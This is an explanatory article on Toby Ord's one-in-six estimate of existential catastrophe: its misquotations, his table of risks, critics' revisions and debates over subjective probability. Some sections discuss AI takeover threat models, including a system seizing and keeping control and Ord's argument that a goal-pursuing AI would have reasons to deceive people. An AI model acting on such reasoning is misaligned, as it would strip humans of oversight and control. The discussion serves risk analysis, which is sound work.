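# Toby Ord's "one in six" estimate of existential risk

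## What the one-in-six claim says and how it is quoted

In his book *The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*, Toby Ord estimated that humanity has about a one in six chance of suffering an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Bloomsbury published the book in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in the United States on 24 March, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Ord, an Australian-born moral philosopher who works on the largest risks facing humanity, was then a senior research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge part of their income to charities they judge highly effective. He also helped start effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their time and money.

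The "precipice" of the title is the period since the invention of nuclear weapons. Ord told Lofthouse (2020), in *We're all playing Russian roulette*, that the risks humans create in this period are far higher than the risks from nature. Three of the book's eight chapters cover the risks one at a time. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord begins with asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars, then covers nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage, and finally engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence. In the sixth chapter, he combines the risks into a single total of one in six.

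### What the number measures

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens it. The post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both definitions alongside the older ones of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whom Ord credits with the concept. Potential here means everything that humanity could still do or become, so a disaster can kill an enormous number of people without being an existential catastrophe. The Black Death, for example, killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, but Europe recovered.

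In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts the ways humanity's potential can be lost into three types, according to the kind of future that remains. The first is extinction, a world without humans, which could follow an asteroid strike that nobody survives. The second is unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation, which could follow a war so destructive that the survivors' descendants never again manage more than scattered subsistence farming. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues but in a terrible form that it can never leave, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody is ever able to overthrow. A collapse must be both global and irreversible to count, according to *Existential catastrophe*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

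Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the moment humanity loses its potential, even if the deaths come later, as he explained in the podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). If an asteroid is approaching, the catastrophe happens at the last moment when a deflection programme could still have worked or people could still have stored enough food, which may be years before the impact. Likewise, if warming passes a point of no return in this century and brings down civilisation in a later one, Ord counts the catastrophe in this century. He dates it this way because he thinks people should focus on the time when they can still do something. An existential catastrophe could therefore have happened by 2120 even if the world were still full of people, some of whom might not know it had happened.

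Ord's "one in six" is a subjective probability, or credence, which is a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen, given their evidence. A commuter who has watched the weather and the strike notices might put the chance that her train is cancelled tomorrow at one in six, meaning that she finds a cancellation about as likely as rolling a three on a fair die. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to "cordon off" his subjective estimates from the scientific figures elsewhere in the book, such as astronomers' odds of an impact, and that he did not expect readers to feel compelled to accept them. He gave them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a whole book on these risks and describe them only in words. A reader could not tell whether a "serious" risk meant one in a million or one in ten. He claims only that the estimates are of the right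 order of magnitude, meaning the nearest power of ten.

In his one-in-six estimate, Ord also assumes that people will recognize these dangers and act against them. If their efforts stayed at about the present level, his estimate would be roughly one in three.

### Russian roulette and Martin Rees

In the book, Ord compares the one-in-six risk to the chance of dying in a single round of Russian roulette, with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver. Lofthouse connects the comparison with an earlier book, *Our Final Century* (2003), by the Cambridge cosmologist Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal. Rees wrote that anyone who did not place a very low value on life would find the game an "imprudent – indeed blazingly foolish – gamble to have taken".

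The past tense at the end suggests that Rees was looking back in 2003, probably at Cold War nuclear deterrence. He compared deterrence to Russian roulette "with one or two bullets" in a 2012 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, written for the fiftieth anniversary of the Cuban missile crisis. He wrote that he would not have chosen to run a one-in-three or even a one-in-six chance of a war that killed hundreds of millions, even if the alternative were a certain Soviet invasion of Western Europe. That was a gamble with nuclear weapons that humanity had already survived, whereas Ord uses the same image for all existential risks over the next hundred years combined.

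Rees did make an estimate for the twenty-first century in *Our Final Century*, but both the number and the event it describes differ from Ord's. Tickell's *A darker future for our pale blue dot* quotes him as giving "our present civilisation" no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Rees explained in Vision's *Our Fragile Future* that he meant a 50 percent chance of a setback to civilisation as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He thought it unlikely that everyone would be wiped out.

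Rees's one in two can't be meaningfully compared with Ord's one in six, because Rees's setback includes collapses from which people later recover and Ord's catastrophe excludes them. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Rees is more pessimistic. Ord told Lofthouse, "We're estimating different things," and added that, from talking to Rees, he believed Rees would put extinction below one in six. Lofthouse took this to mean that Ord thinks the danger has grown since 2003, but a difference between two people's estimates doesn't show a change over time.

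Others have stretched Rees's number much as they later stretched Ord's. The bookseller QBD Books, in *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, advertises *Our Final Century* by saying that "our species" has only a 50/50 chance of surviving the century. The publisher contributed too, by giving one edition the subtitle "The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival".

### From "existential catastrophe" to "extinction"

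The most common change to Ord's claim is to replace "existential catastrophe" with "extinction", and it began within two days of British publication. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation in the effective altruism movement with Ord among its advisers, released its interview with him on 7 March 2020. The written introduction gives humanity's future "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century". In the recording, the host Robert Wiblin describes Ord's table of estimates as giving the chance that each risk causes "a human extinction within the next hundred years". A minute or two later, Ord more carefully describes one in six as his best guess at how likely humanity is to come out of the century without "our potential intact", whether through extinction, irrevocable collapse "or something similar".

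This episode helped make the figure known within the movement. Wiblin said *The Precipice* would now be the first book he gave anyone who wanted to know what 80,000 Hours does, and the episode's page directs listeners to a Precipice Reading Group that effective altruists ran online. Some summaries of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum present the total as a risk of extinction, a mistake commenters have corrected elsewhere on the site. The forum's entry on *Existential catastrophe* warns that people sometimes confuse this with extinction.

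Newspaper and magazine reviewers varied in how closely they kept to Ord's claim. Chivers (2020), in *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, published on the same day as the podcast, explained that existential risks are risks that everyone dies "or at least that our future will be irrevocably lessened", but a few paragraphs later he reported the number as a one in six chance that we will not survive. In April, AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) kept both "existential catastrophe" and "within 100 years" in the headline, but the article turned Ord's one in a thousand for nuclear war into the odds of "ending humanity". Gibbons (2020), in *Approaching the Precipice*, a review for The Irish Times, departed furthest from the claim, with "a one in six chance of total extinction this century". The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, written for philosophers,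 states the claim as Ord made it, including the three forms of existential catastrophe and the hundred-year period.

Extinction is only one way of losing humanity's potential, so on Ord's figures the chance of extinction within a hundred years is at most one in six, and it is lower if collapse or dystopia makes up any real share of the total. If two thirds of the risk were risk of extinction within the period, a share chosen here for illustration and not taken from Ord, the chance of extinction would be one in nine. The largest entry in Ord's table is unaligned AI, his label for AI whose goals conflict with human values. It is also the risk that could most easily destroy humanity's potential without causing extinction. Ord described it to Wiblin and colleagues as the chance that we lose "control of the future in a negative way", and people could live on for a long time in such a world. The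 Notre Dame reviewer also thought that permanent dystopia makes up a larger part of the risk from AI than of the other risks.

Some of the loose wording comes from Ord himself. He told Lofthouse in the spring of 2020 that there was "a very appreciable chance that this is the end", and when he explained what an existential risk is, he named only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A journalist relying only on that interview would not learn that the term also covers dystopia.

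### From "the next hundred years" to "by 2100"

The period also changes when the estimate is quoted. Ord's hundred years from publication run to 2120, but "this century" ends in 2100. Gibbons, introducing his review on his own website, wrote "by the end of this century". In the academic paper *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad quotes Ord's phrase "one in six: Russian roulette" with its page number and keeps "existential catastrophe", but gives the date as "by 2100".

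Ord himself said "this century" several times in the 80,000 Hours interview, and using it in place of "the next hundred years" changes the estimate only slightly. If the risk were spread evenly over the hundred years (an illustrative assumption that Ord does not make), the chance for the first eighty would be about 13.6 percent, or one in seven. Ord's estimate is meant only to give the right power of ten, so it is not precise enough to distinguish one in seven from one in six.

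It is more of a problem that Thorstad lists Ord's figure beside estimates for different events. To show that high estimates of existential risk are common, he cites Ord's one in six, Rees's 50 percent for the collapse of civilisation, and a median of 19 percent for human extinction by 2100, from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference. Someone could accept Rees's figure and still think Ord's far too large, so the estimates agree less than they appear to. This does Thorstad's paper little harm, because he labels each event correctly and his argument needs only the premise that some people hold such pessimistic views. But a reader who copies the numbers without the labels could mistake them for estimates of the same event.

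### Andrew Leigh's version

In politics, the figure has been used longest in Australia, by Andrew Leigh, an economist and Labor member of parliament. Leigh published *What's the Worst That Could Happen? Existential Risk and Extreme Politics* in 2021. In a Lowy Institute article about the book, *What's the worst that could happen?*, he credits Ord with putting the chance of "a species-ending event in the next century" at one in six. He writes that humanity is playing Russian roulette once a century, and that if this continues for another millennium, there is a five in six chance that humans never reach the year 3000. His arithmetic is right, since ten rounds at one in six leave about a 16 percent chance of survival, but it assumes that the risk stays at one in six every century. Ord expects the risk to change. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the precipice could last only a handful of centuries,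 because humanity either fails or brings the risk down.

Later accounts follow Leigh's wording more than Ord's. The Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia, in *What's the worst that could happen?*, introduced Leigh's book with a one in six chance that humanity "could be wiped out". In October 2023, after Leigh used the number in a speech in Melbourne, the data scientist Steven Stern questioned whether anyone could check such a probability. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (Stern, 2023) correctly quotes Ord's "existential catastrophe" in its opening paragraph, under a headline about extinction "this century".

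Leigh was still using the figure on 21 May 2026, when he gave the Giblin Lecture at the University of Tasmania, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He defined extinction as the complete loss of the species, with "No survivors, no recovery, no second act", and in the next sentence gave Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe" within a hundred years. This is the clearest of the misquotations, because the definition excludes two of the three outcomes that Ord's number covers. Leigh partly corrected it later in the lecture, when he allowed that a disaster which permanently prevents recovery could belong in the same category. He also called the figure "one estimate" and warned that probabilities in this area are hard to specify. He did not mention that Ord's figure already assumes a serious effort to reduce the risks, which matters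 because the lecture is about how little societies spend on reducing them.

The press repeated the strict version. *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*, an AAP wire story about the lecture, gave Leigh's definition alongside the one-in-six figure, which it still called "one estimate". In a radio interview that day, transcribed by the Australian Treasury (2026), Leigh shortened the claim further, to a single sentence that gave one in six as "the chance of human extinction" and did not name Ord.

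## How Ord arrived at the figure

Ord's total comes from a table in *The Precipice* with a separate estimate for each source of risk. He discussed most of the rows with Wiblin and colleagues. Michael Aird reproduced the whole table on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020) and questioned several of the numbers. Ord gives only the odds, and the percentages below are conversions for comparison. "Anthropogenic" risks come from human activity.

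| Source of risk | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
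| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

Ord says that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, a margin that some readers find surprisingly narrow.

Ord published no derivation for most of the rows. He told Wiblin and colleagues that a number is not a summary of the two pages he spends explaining a risk, and in the book he says he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages. In a long critical review for the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020, James Fodor objected that this leaves a critic nothing to check. That is largely true of engineered pandemics and the two catch-all rows, "other" and "unforeseen". The estimates for natural risks and AI are easier to check.

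### Natural risks and the survival argument

Asteroids are the best understood of the risks. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres across has about a one in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in an average century. For the next century the chance is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers think they have found all four such asteroids in near-Earth orbits, and none is on course to hit. Comets of that size are about as likely to hit in an average century, and they are harder to spot and deflect. Nobody can calculate whether people would survive such an impact, perhaps on stockpiled food, so Ord's estimate of one in a million for asteroids and comets is partly his own judgement.

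Judgement matters more in the estimate for supervolcanoes. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a one in 200 chance per century of an eruption that throws out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock. He puts the existential risk fifty times lower, because humans have already survived eruptions on this scale.

A list of known hazards will miss any that nobody has discovered yet. Scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids make impact craters, and Ord sees no sign that such discoveries are ending. He therefore uses a second argument that covers every natural risk, known or unknown. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 percent a century, the chance of lasting that long would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about 2 in a billion, so the true risk must be far lower.

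Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) worked this out in detail in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. They assumed a constant extinction rate μ, so that the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−μ*t*), and asked which rates would make 200,000 years of survival too unlikely to believe. At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long is about one in a million, so they treated higher rates as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance is one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower than that. If the record starts with the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a one-in-ten chance of survival is 1 in 870,000 a year.

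Per century, these limits are roughly 1 in 140, 1 in 870 and 1 in 8,700. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports that Ord's book puts all natural risk together at 1 in 10,000 per century. The 2,000-century record of *Homo sapiens* can't establish an estimate that low by itself. The estimate also needs support from the longer record of the genus or from the direct estimates for asteroids and volcanoes.

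Only a species that has survived can look back on its own record, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the time a species needs before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, this ability arrives by chance, and survivorship bias changes their limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two, however slow the process usually is. If the extinction rate were high, the few species that lasted long enough to gain the ability would mostly be ones that developed it quickly, and they would see a short record behind them. This reasoning fails only if the ability takes a nearly fixed time of close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because modern behaviour appeared in some African communities more than 100,000 years before it became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Their limits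 also fit the extinction rates of other mammals.

The argument has a narrower scope than Ord's table. It covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history, and it works best for extinction. Ord accepts, as Aird notes, that it applies less neatly to unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. It can't put an upper limit on the risk from a technology that earlier generations didn't have.

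### Pandemics

Naturally arising pandemics fall between the two kinds of risk. People travel far more than their ancestors did and carry diseases with them, but they also have antibiotics, quarantine and an understanding of germs, and they live in many more places. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it was hard to know how these changes balance out, and he left the risk at about the natural level, 1 in 10,000.

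Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher than his estimate for natural pandemics, mainly because someone may be trying to cause the harm. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and it favours deadliness only when that helps them spread. A military programme tries to make a disease worse, and a cult that wants to end humanity would try to kill everyone, although with far fewer resources. Ord puts little of the risk on "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make a pathogen more infectious or deadly in order to study it, because the results are still fairly close to the wild disease. These are good reasons to put the risk from engineered pandemics above the risk from natural ones, but they don't explain why the number is 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 300.

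Fodor thinks it should be about 1 in 500,000. He splits an extinction by engineered pandemic into five steps and gives each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

- a pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible (1 percent)
- someone could engineer it within a century (10 percent)
- someone actually makes and releases it (20 percent)
- public health measures fail in every major country (10 percent)
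- tests, treatments and vaccines all come too late (10 percent)

Multiplying these together gives 2 in a million. Fodor's strongest points are about the first and third steps. A pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of people to leave fewer than about 7,000 survivors, and its makers would have trouble testing it in secret. He also corrects the impression left by one of Ord's examples, an experiment that made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ord mentions that the original strain killed an estimated 60 percent of infected people, but none of the ferrets that caught the airborne version died.

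However, Fodor's calculation covers only extinction, while Ord's 1 in 30 also includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. In the discussion under Aird's post, one participant made a similar distinction, saying that a pathogen that kills everyone seems much less likely than one that kills enough people to cause an existential catastrophe indirectly. Fodor answers that parts of Mesoamerica lost up to 90 percent of their population in the sixteenth century without the end of civilisation there. But those societies had outsiders around them, and after a global pandemic there would be none. His argument supports a figure well below 1 in 30 for extinction, but it is weaker against Ord's estimate for extinction and unrecoverable collapse combined.

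### Artificial intelligence

The AI estimate is the only large one for which Ord has given a calculation. He told Wiblin and colleagues that there is about a 50 percent chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity within the century and, if they do, an 80 percent chance that humanity stays in charge of its future. That leaves a 20 percent chance of losing control in that case, or 10 percent overall. Humans control the future of life on Earth because of abilities that no other animal has, and Ord is concerned that a more capable system would take that control from them.

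In the book he bases the 50 percent on the overall view of AI experts. One survey found that researchers on average gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. But Fodor points to a note in the book which says that researchers who answered a version of the question about occupations put the even chance at 2138, after Ord's hundred years end. The wording of the question therefore affects the first number a good deal. (Ord has since told Wiblin that human-level general AI could easily be more than a decade away.)

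There is less evidence for the 20 percent figure. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI an 18 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a later survey in which the median expert gave an extremely bad outcome a 5 percent chance. Ord's figure is close to the first estimate and four times the second.

It is also unclear which outcomes the row includes. Aird lists five ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe:

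- it doesn't try to do what its operators want
- it tries, but makes a catastrophic mistake
- it obeys operators who are malicious or hungry for power
- it serves the values people think they have and misses the ones that matter
- it destabilises something else, such as nuclear deterrence

Ord's chapter is mostly about a sudden takeover by AI. He also mentions deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines as "other threats", but doesn't say whether his one in ten estimate for AI covers them. If it doesn't, the full risk from AI on his view is above one in ten. In the interview, he talks about whether humanity stays in charge of its future, which fits a sudden takeover and a slow handover equally well. It fits a human tyrant with obedient machines much less well, and that case may belong in the "other" row, which includes dystopias.

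Fodor puts the AI risk at 1 in 2,000. He accepts Ord's 50 percent chance of human-level AI, then gives 10 percent to each of three further steps: that the AI can take power, that it has a reason to, and that it causes extinction or keeps control permanently. Their disagreement is therefore entirely about the risk once such a system exists, which Ord puts at 20 percent and Fodor at 0.1 percent. Fodor argues that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. Stalin and Hitler rose by taking over existing institutions and winning people's loyalty, which he thinks would be hard for a machine without a body. He also argues that Ord assumes an AI that maximises a fixed reward, whereas people often settle for what is good enough, and that an AI in control might later change its goals.

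Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Fodor. He saw no reason why a machine couldn't build relationships through a screen, as people were doing in 2020. He also put the chance that an AI misaligned enough to have subjugated humanity would later change its mind at less than 1 percent. Using Fodor's steps, which describe a single dominant system, Shah estimated the risk at about 1 percent. When he changed the scenario to many AI systems acting together, he got 8 percent, close to Ord's number. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that one of Shah's arguments relied on perfect optimisers that nobody is going to build, though he was worried about AI for other reasons.

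Shah's argument about permanence is stronger than Fodor's. If Fodor's last step is changed from 10 percent to Shah's 99 percent and the others are left alone, his estimate rises tenfold to about 1 in 200. Fodor's objection that deep learning doesn't generalise well beyond the task it was trained on is also now out of date. Shah had predicted that within five years AI would work well on tasks with no clear score, and in March 2023 he added that ChatGPT had shown this. The remaining disagreement is about whether such systems would seek power and get it, and neither man had data on that.

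### The "other" and "unforeseen" risks

Ord's 1 in 50 for "other" anthropogenic risks covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Aird was surprised that this estimate was 20 times as large as the one for nuclear war, and that the one for "unforeseen" risks was 33 times as large. With only five risks in the "other" category, at least one must be well above 1 in 1,000, and Aird guessed that it was dystopia or nanotechnology. He was more inclined to cut the 1 in 1,000 for other environmental damage, which covers problems like overpopulation and the loss of species, though he said he had no real argument for doing so.

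A commenter named Tobias thought the estimates too high. If unknown dangers had a 3 percent chance of ending humanity, he asked, wouldn't smaller disasters of the same kind, killing perhaps a tenth of the population, be much more common? Wars and pandemics follow that pattern, with many small ones for each large one. Another commenter replied that some dangers, such as a physics experiment that destroys everything or nothing, have no small version. A more general reply was that most unforeseen risks will probably come from technologies that don't exist yet, so nobody has had a chance to see the small disasters either. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues similarly write that a century ago, the existential risks from nuclear weapons and climate change might have seemed extremely implausible.

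That history justifies including a row for unforeseen risks, but it is almost no help in estimating their probability, since 1 in 300 would fit it about as well as 1 in 30.

### Adding the rows together

This illustrative arithmetic does not come from Ord. The rows add up to about 19 percent, but simple addition counts some futures twice because two of these catastrophes could happen in the same century. If the risks are independent, multiplying together the chances of escaping each one gives an 82.2 percent chance of escaping them all, and therefore a total risk of 17.8 percent. That is about one in 5.6, which rounds to Ord's one in six.

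Independence is only an assumption. A war between great powers could make several of the risks worse at once. If the risks tend to occur together in this way, the same estimates in the table combine to a lower total, though it can't be less than 10 percent, the estimate for AI alone.

AI makes up more than half of the sum, and the four largest rows make up 98 percent. The total therefore depends heavily on a few of the least certain inputs:

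| Change to Ord's rows | Total if independent |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8% |
| AI at 1 in 30 | about 12% |
| AI at 3 in 10 | about 36% |
| Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage all tripled | 18.3% |
| "Other" and "unforeseen" removed | 13.3% |
| Fodor's figures for AI and engineered pandemics | 5.6% |

Fodor's figures still give a total of about one in 18, nearly all of it from the "other" and "unforeseen" rows, which he did not revise. Anyone who accepts his review and wants a total well below 5 percent also has to reject the estimates in those rows.

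### Why the estimate assumes a response

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he allowed for humanity's response because a probability normally means a best guess at whether something will happen, taking into account whatever people do to stop it. His "business as usual" figure, for a world that keeps to its present efforts, is one in three, which he compares to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He expects humanity to remove one bullet before pulling the trigger, and thinks a serious effort could remove both.

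Ord said that one in three, his estimate under business as usual, might in some sense be the better headline figure, because it shows how much risk humanity could remove. But he finds business as usual hard to define. It could mean that efforts to reduce risk stay at today's level, or that they keep growing at today's rate.

Most of the reduction would have to come from AI and engineered pandemics, since the other named risks are too small to make much difference. Doubling both estimates would bring the total to about 30 percent if the risks are independent, or 32 percent if they are simply added, which is close to Ord's one in three. The difference could be larger for AI. McAleese thinks the risk would be far above 10 percent without any AI safety work, and estimated it at about 50 percent if someone had built a superintelligent system in 2022.

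Ord expects people to act because the danger will become harder to ignore as these technologies mature, especially if there are near misses. The search for asteroids is a precedent. After scientists proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs, astronomers won support from both parties in the US Congress for a programme to find dangerous asteroids. By 2020 they had found about 95 percent of those between 1 and 10 kilometres across. But when Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked whether other risks might get similar treatment, Ord was "not that optimistic". He said the astronomers had been lucky that a comet crashed into Jupiter and that Hollywood made two films about impacts.

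## Objections to giving one subjective number, and the replies

Fodor and Aird mostly disputed particular rows of Ord's table. Other critics doubt that anyone should put a single number on such a risk, or think that people draw the wrong conclusions from the number.

### Probability without repeated cases

Stern, the data scientist who responded to Andrew Leigh's speech, starts with weather forecasts. No day can be repeated to see how often it rains, but anyone can check a forecaster who says "1 in 6" on many different days, because it should rain on about a sixth of them. Statisticians call this match between forecasts and outcomes calibration. There is no similar series of existential catastrophes, so nobody can check whether Ord's estimates are calibrated. Asteroids come closest to an exception. Stern cites a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti, who used the history of impacts on the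 Moon to put the chance of an extinction-level hit in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. Ord's estimate of one in a million is 300 times as high, though it also covers comets.

Stern therefore suggests reading the table as a ranking, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids. He thinks the figure of one in six is mainly useful for its psychological effect, since 1 in 100 might feel small enough to ignore and 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving.

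Ord gives numbers because he finds words like "serious" too vague, but rankings have the same problem. He told Wiblin and colleagues that even a one-in-a-million risk can justify a precaution, just as people wear a seat belt on a drive to the shops. If Ord cut every estimate a thousandfold, AI would still top the list, but the case for spending money on it would be very different. Stern calls the ranking view Bayesian, but Bayesians normally care about the size of a probability as well, for instance when deciding which bets to take. Stern is right that nobody can confirm the sizes here, though Ord never asked readers to accept them.

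### The "factor of 3" margin

Ord writes in the caption to his table that each estimate "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird's first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" He joked that the estimates could be off by a factor of 10 to 50 "if they really put their backs into it". He also pointed out that Ord's largest estimates could be too high by a much bigger factor than they could be too low. A risk Ord puts at 1 in 10 can't be a hundred times higher, but it could be a hundred times lower.

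A commenter, MichaelStJules, thought the margin came from Ord rounding each estimate to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is about 1 in 316, which differs from each by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of 10. An estimate wrong by more than that factor would have rounded to a different power of ten, so "the right order of magnitude" and "within a factor of 3" would mean the same thing. Aird agreed with the arithmetic but was still surprised, because Ord would still be claiming to know the right power of ten. Ord had also argued, in the book and in earlier papers, that people should allow for the chance that their whole model of a problem is wrong.

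Rounding to powers of ten doesn't explain all of Ord's table. Eight of the eleven estimates are powers of ten, but the two estimates of 1 in 30 and the 1 in 50 for "other" risks are not, and those three make up almost half of the sum.

Ord's interview comments suggest a wider margin of error than the caption does. He called a 2 percent risk from AI "not all that different" from his own 10 percent, since a little evidence could move someone by a factor of five and the same actions would make sense either way. He also described his AI estimate as an average over a broad range. In a hypothetical case, someone who gives equal weight to 1 percent and 19 percent would report 10 percent but expect to move far from it after learning more. The interview fits better with a possibility Aird allowed, that Ord meant only that an error of a factor of 3 wouldn't surprise him and that larger errors were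 possible.

### Use in public policy

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments relying on such forecasts, though not to forecasting as an academic exercise. They wrote only about AI, but AI makes up more than half of Ord's total. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, burdens people who may not share its fears, so it has to give them reasons. A number can't serve as a reason unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor look for that explanation in past cases, in theory and in personal judgement.

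Narayanan and Kapoor think the comparisons people have proposed for AI, with animal extinctions, industrial accidents and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Car insurers, by contrast, can estimate risk from past accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20 percent.

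Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rare large ones, and use nuclear test data to work out how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalent for AI is an attempt to predict when machines will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Even if that estimate were right, it wouldn't show whether people could control those machines.

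The estimate must then rest on judgement, and people's judgements differ enormously. After participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had spent months trying to persuade one another, a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed professional-grade forecaster still differed at least a hundredfold on the risk of extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions gives almost no evidence about whether to trust their estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which of the two was better under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, and about a trillion under the Brier score, another standard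 method.

This argument is weaker against a figure as high as Ord's. Someone who kept giving a 10 percent chance to things that almost never happen would soon look wrong. If 10 percent were correct for each of 50 independent events, the chance that none of them happened would be about half a percent (this example is not from Narayanan and Kapoor). Ord's estimate can't be tested this way because there are no comparable events to collect and his hundred years have barely begun.

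Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for measuring forecasters' accuracy, is now involved in an attempt to get round this. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the project, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The smaller disasters are observable and may provide some information about the larger ones. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal doubts that kind of inference, because AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and a trend would describe present systems, not the future ones people worry about.

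Harford also doubts that an accurate number would be enough. He describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power, but didn't ask whether customers would want it in mainframes or in laptops. Ord's total similarly doesn't show a government which risks to prepare for, so his separate estimates for each risk are more useful for that purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates of AI risk are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about extinction. They conclude that governments should adopt measures that would help even if the risk were negligible, and should not restrict AI development, because restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident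 that restrictions would make it worse, and that good policies should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

Ord addressed a related objection in 2020, when Arden Koehler asked why he didn't start from a low estimate and move away from it only on strong evidence. He answered that scientists often respond to a radical claim by saying "prove it", which may help protect science from false alarms but is a poor guide to what to believe. "You should take a realistic stance on everything," he said. If people built something more intelligent than themselves, he saw no reason to start out almost certain that they would stay in control. He would put the chance that they wouldn't between 5 and 95 percent. Wiblin added that 95 percent confidence in a good outcome is a strong claim about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

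Koehler objected that on this approach people would worry most about whatever they understood least. Ord agreed that ignorance alone isn't enough to justify concern. He said he would be much less concerned about AI without two positive arguments: that humans owe their power to their intelligence, and that a system pursuing a goal would have reasons to deceive people and take control from them.

A sceptic can also calculate a low starting estimate. William MacAskill, another founder of effective altruism, argued that if humanity might last a million centuries, the chance that this one is the most important should start at around one in a million. Ord objected that this would make extinction this century seem almost impossible before anyone had looked at the evidence. Humanity can go extinct only once, so he gives more weight to earlier centuries than to later ones. About 5 percent of all the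 people who have ever lived are alive today, so he would start nearer one in 20.

These are good answers to someone who treats a lack of evidence as proof of safety, but they don't address Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint, that a government needs reasons it can show to people who disagree. If Ord's range of 5 to 95 percent is combined with his even chance that people build such a machine, the risk could be anywhere from 2.5 to 47.5 percent (an illustrative calculation, not Ord's). His argument about starting points doesn't explain why he chose 10 percent.

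### The optimizer's curse

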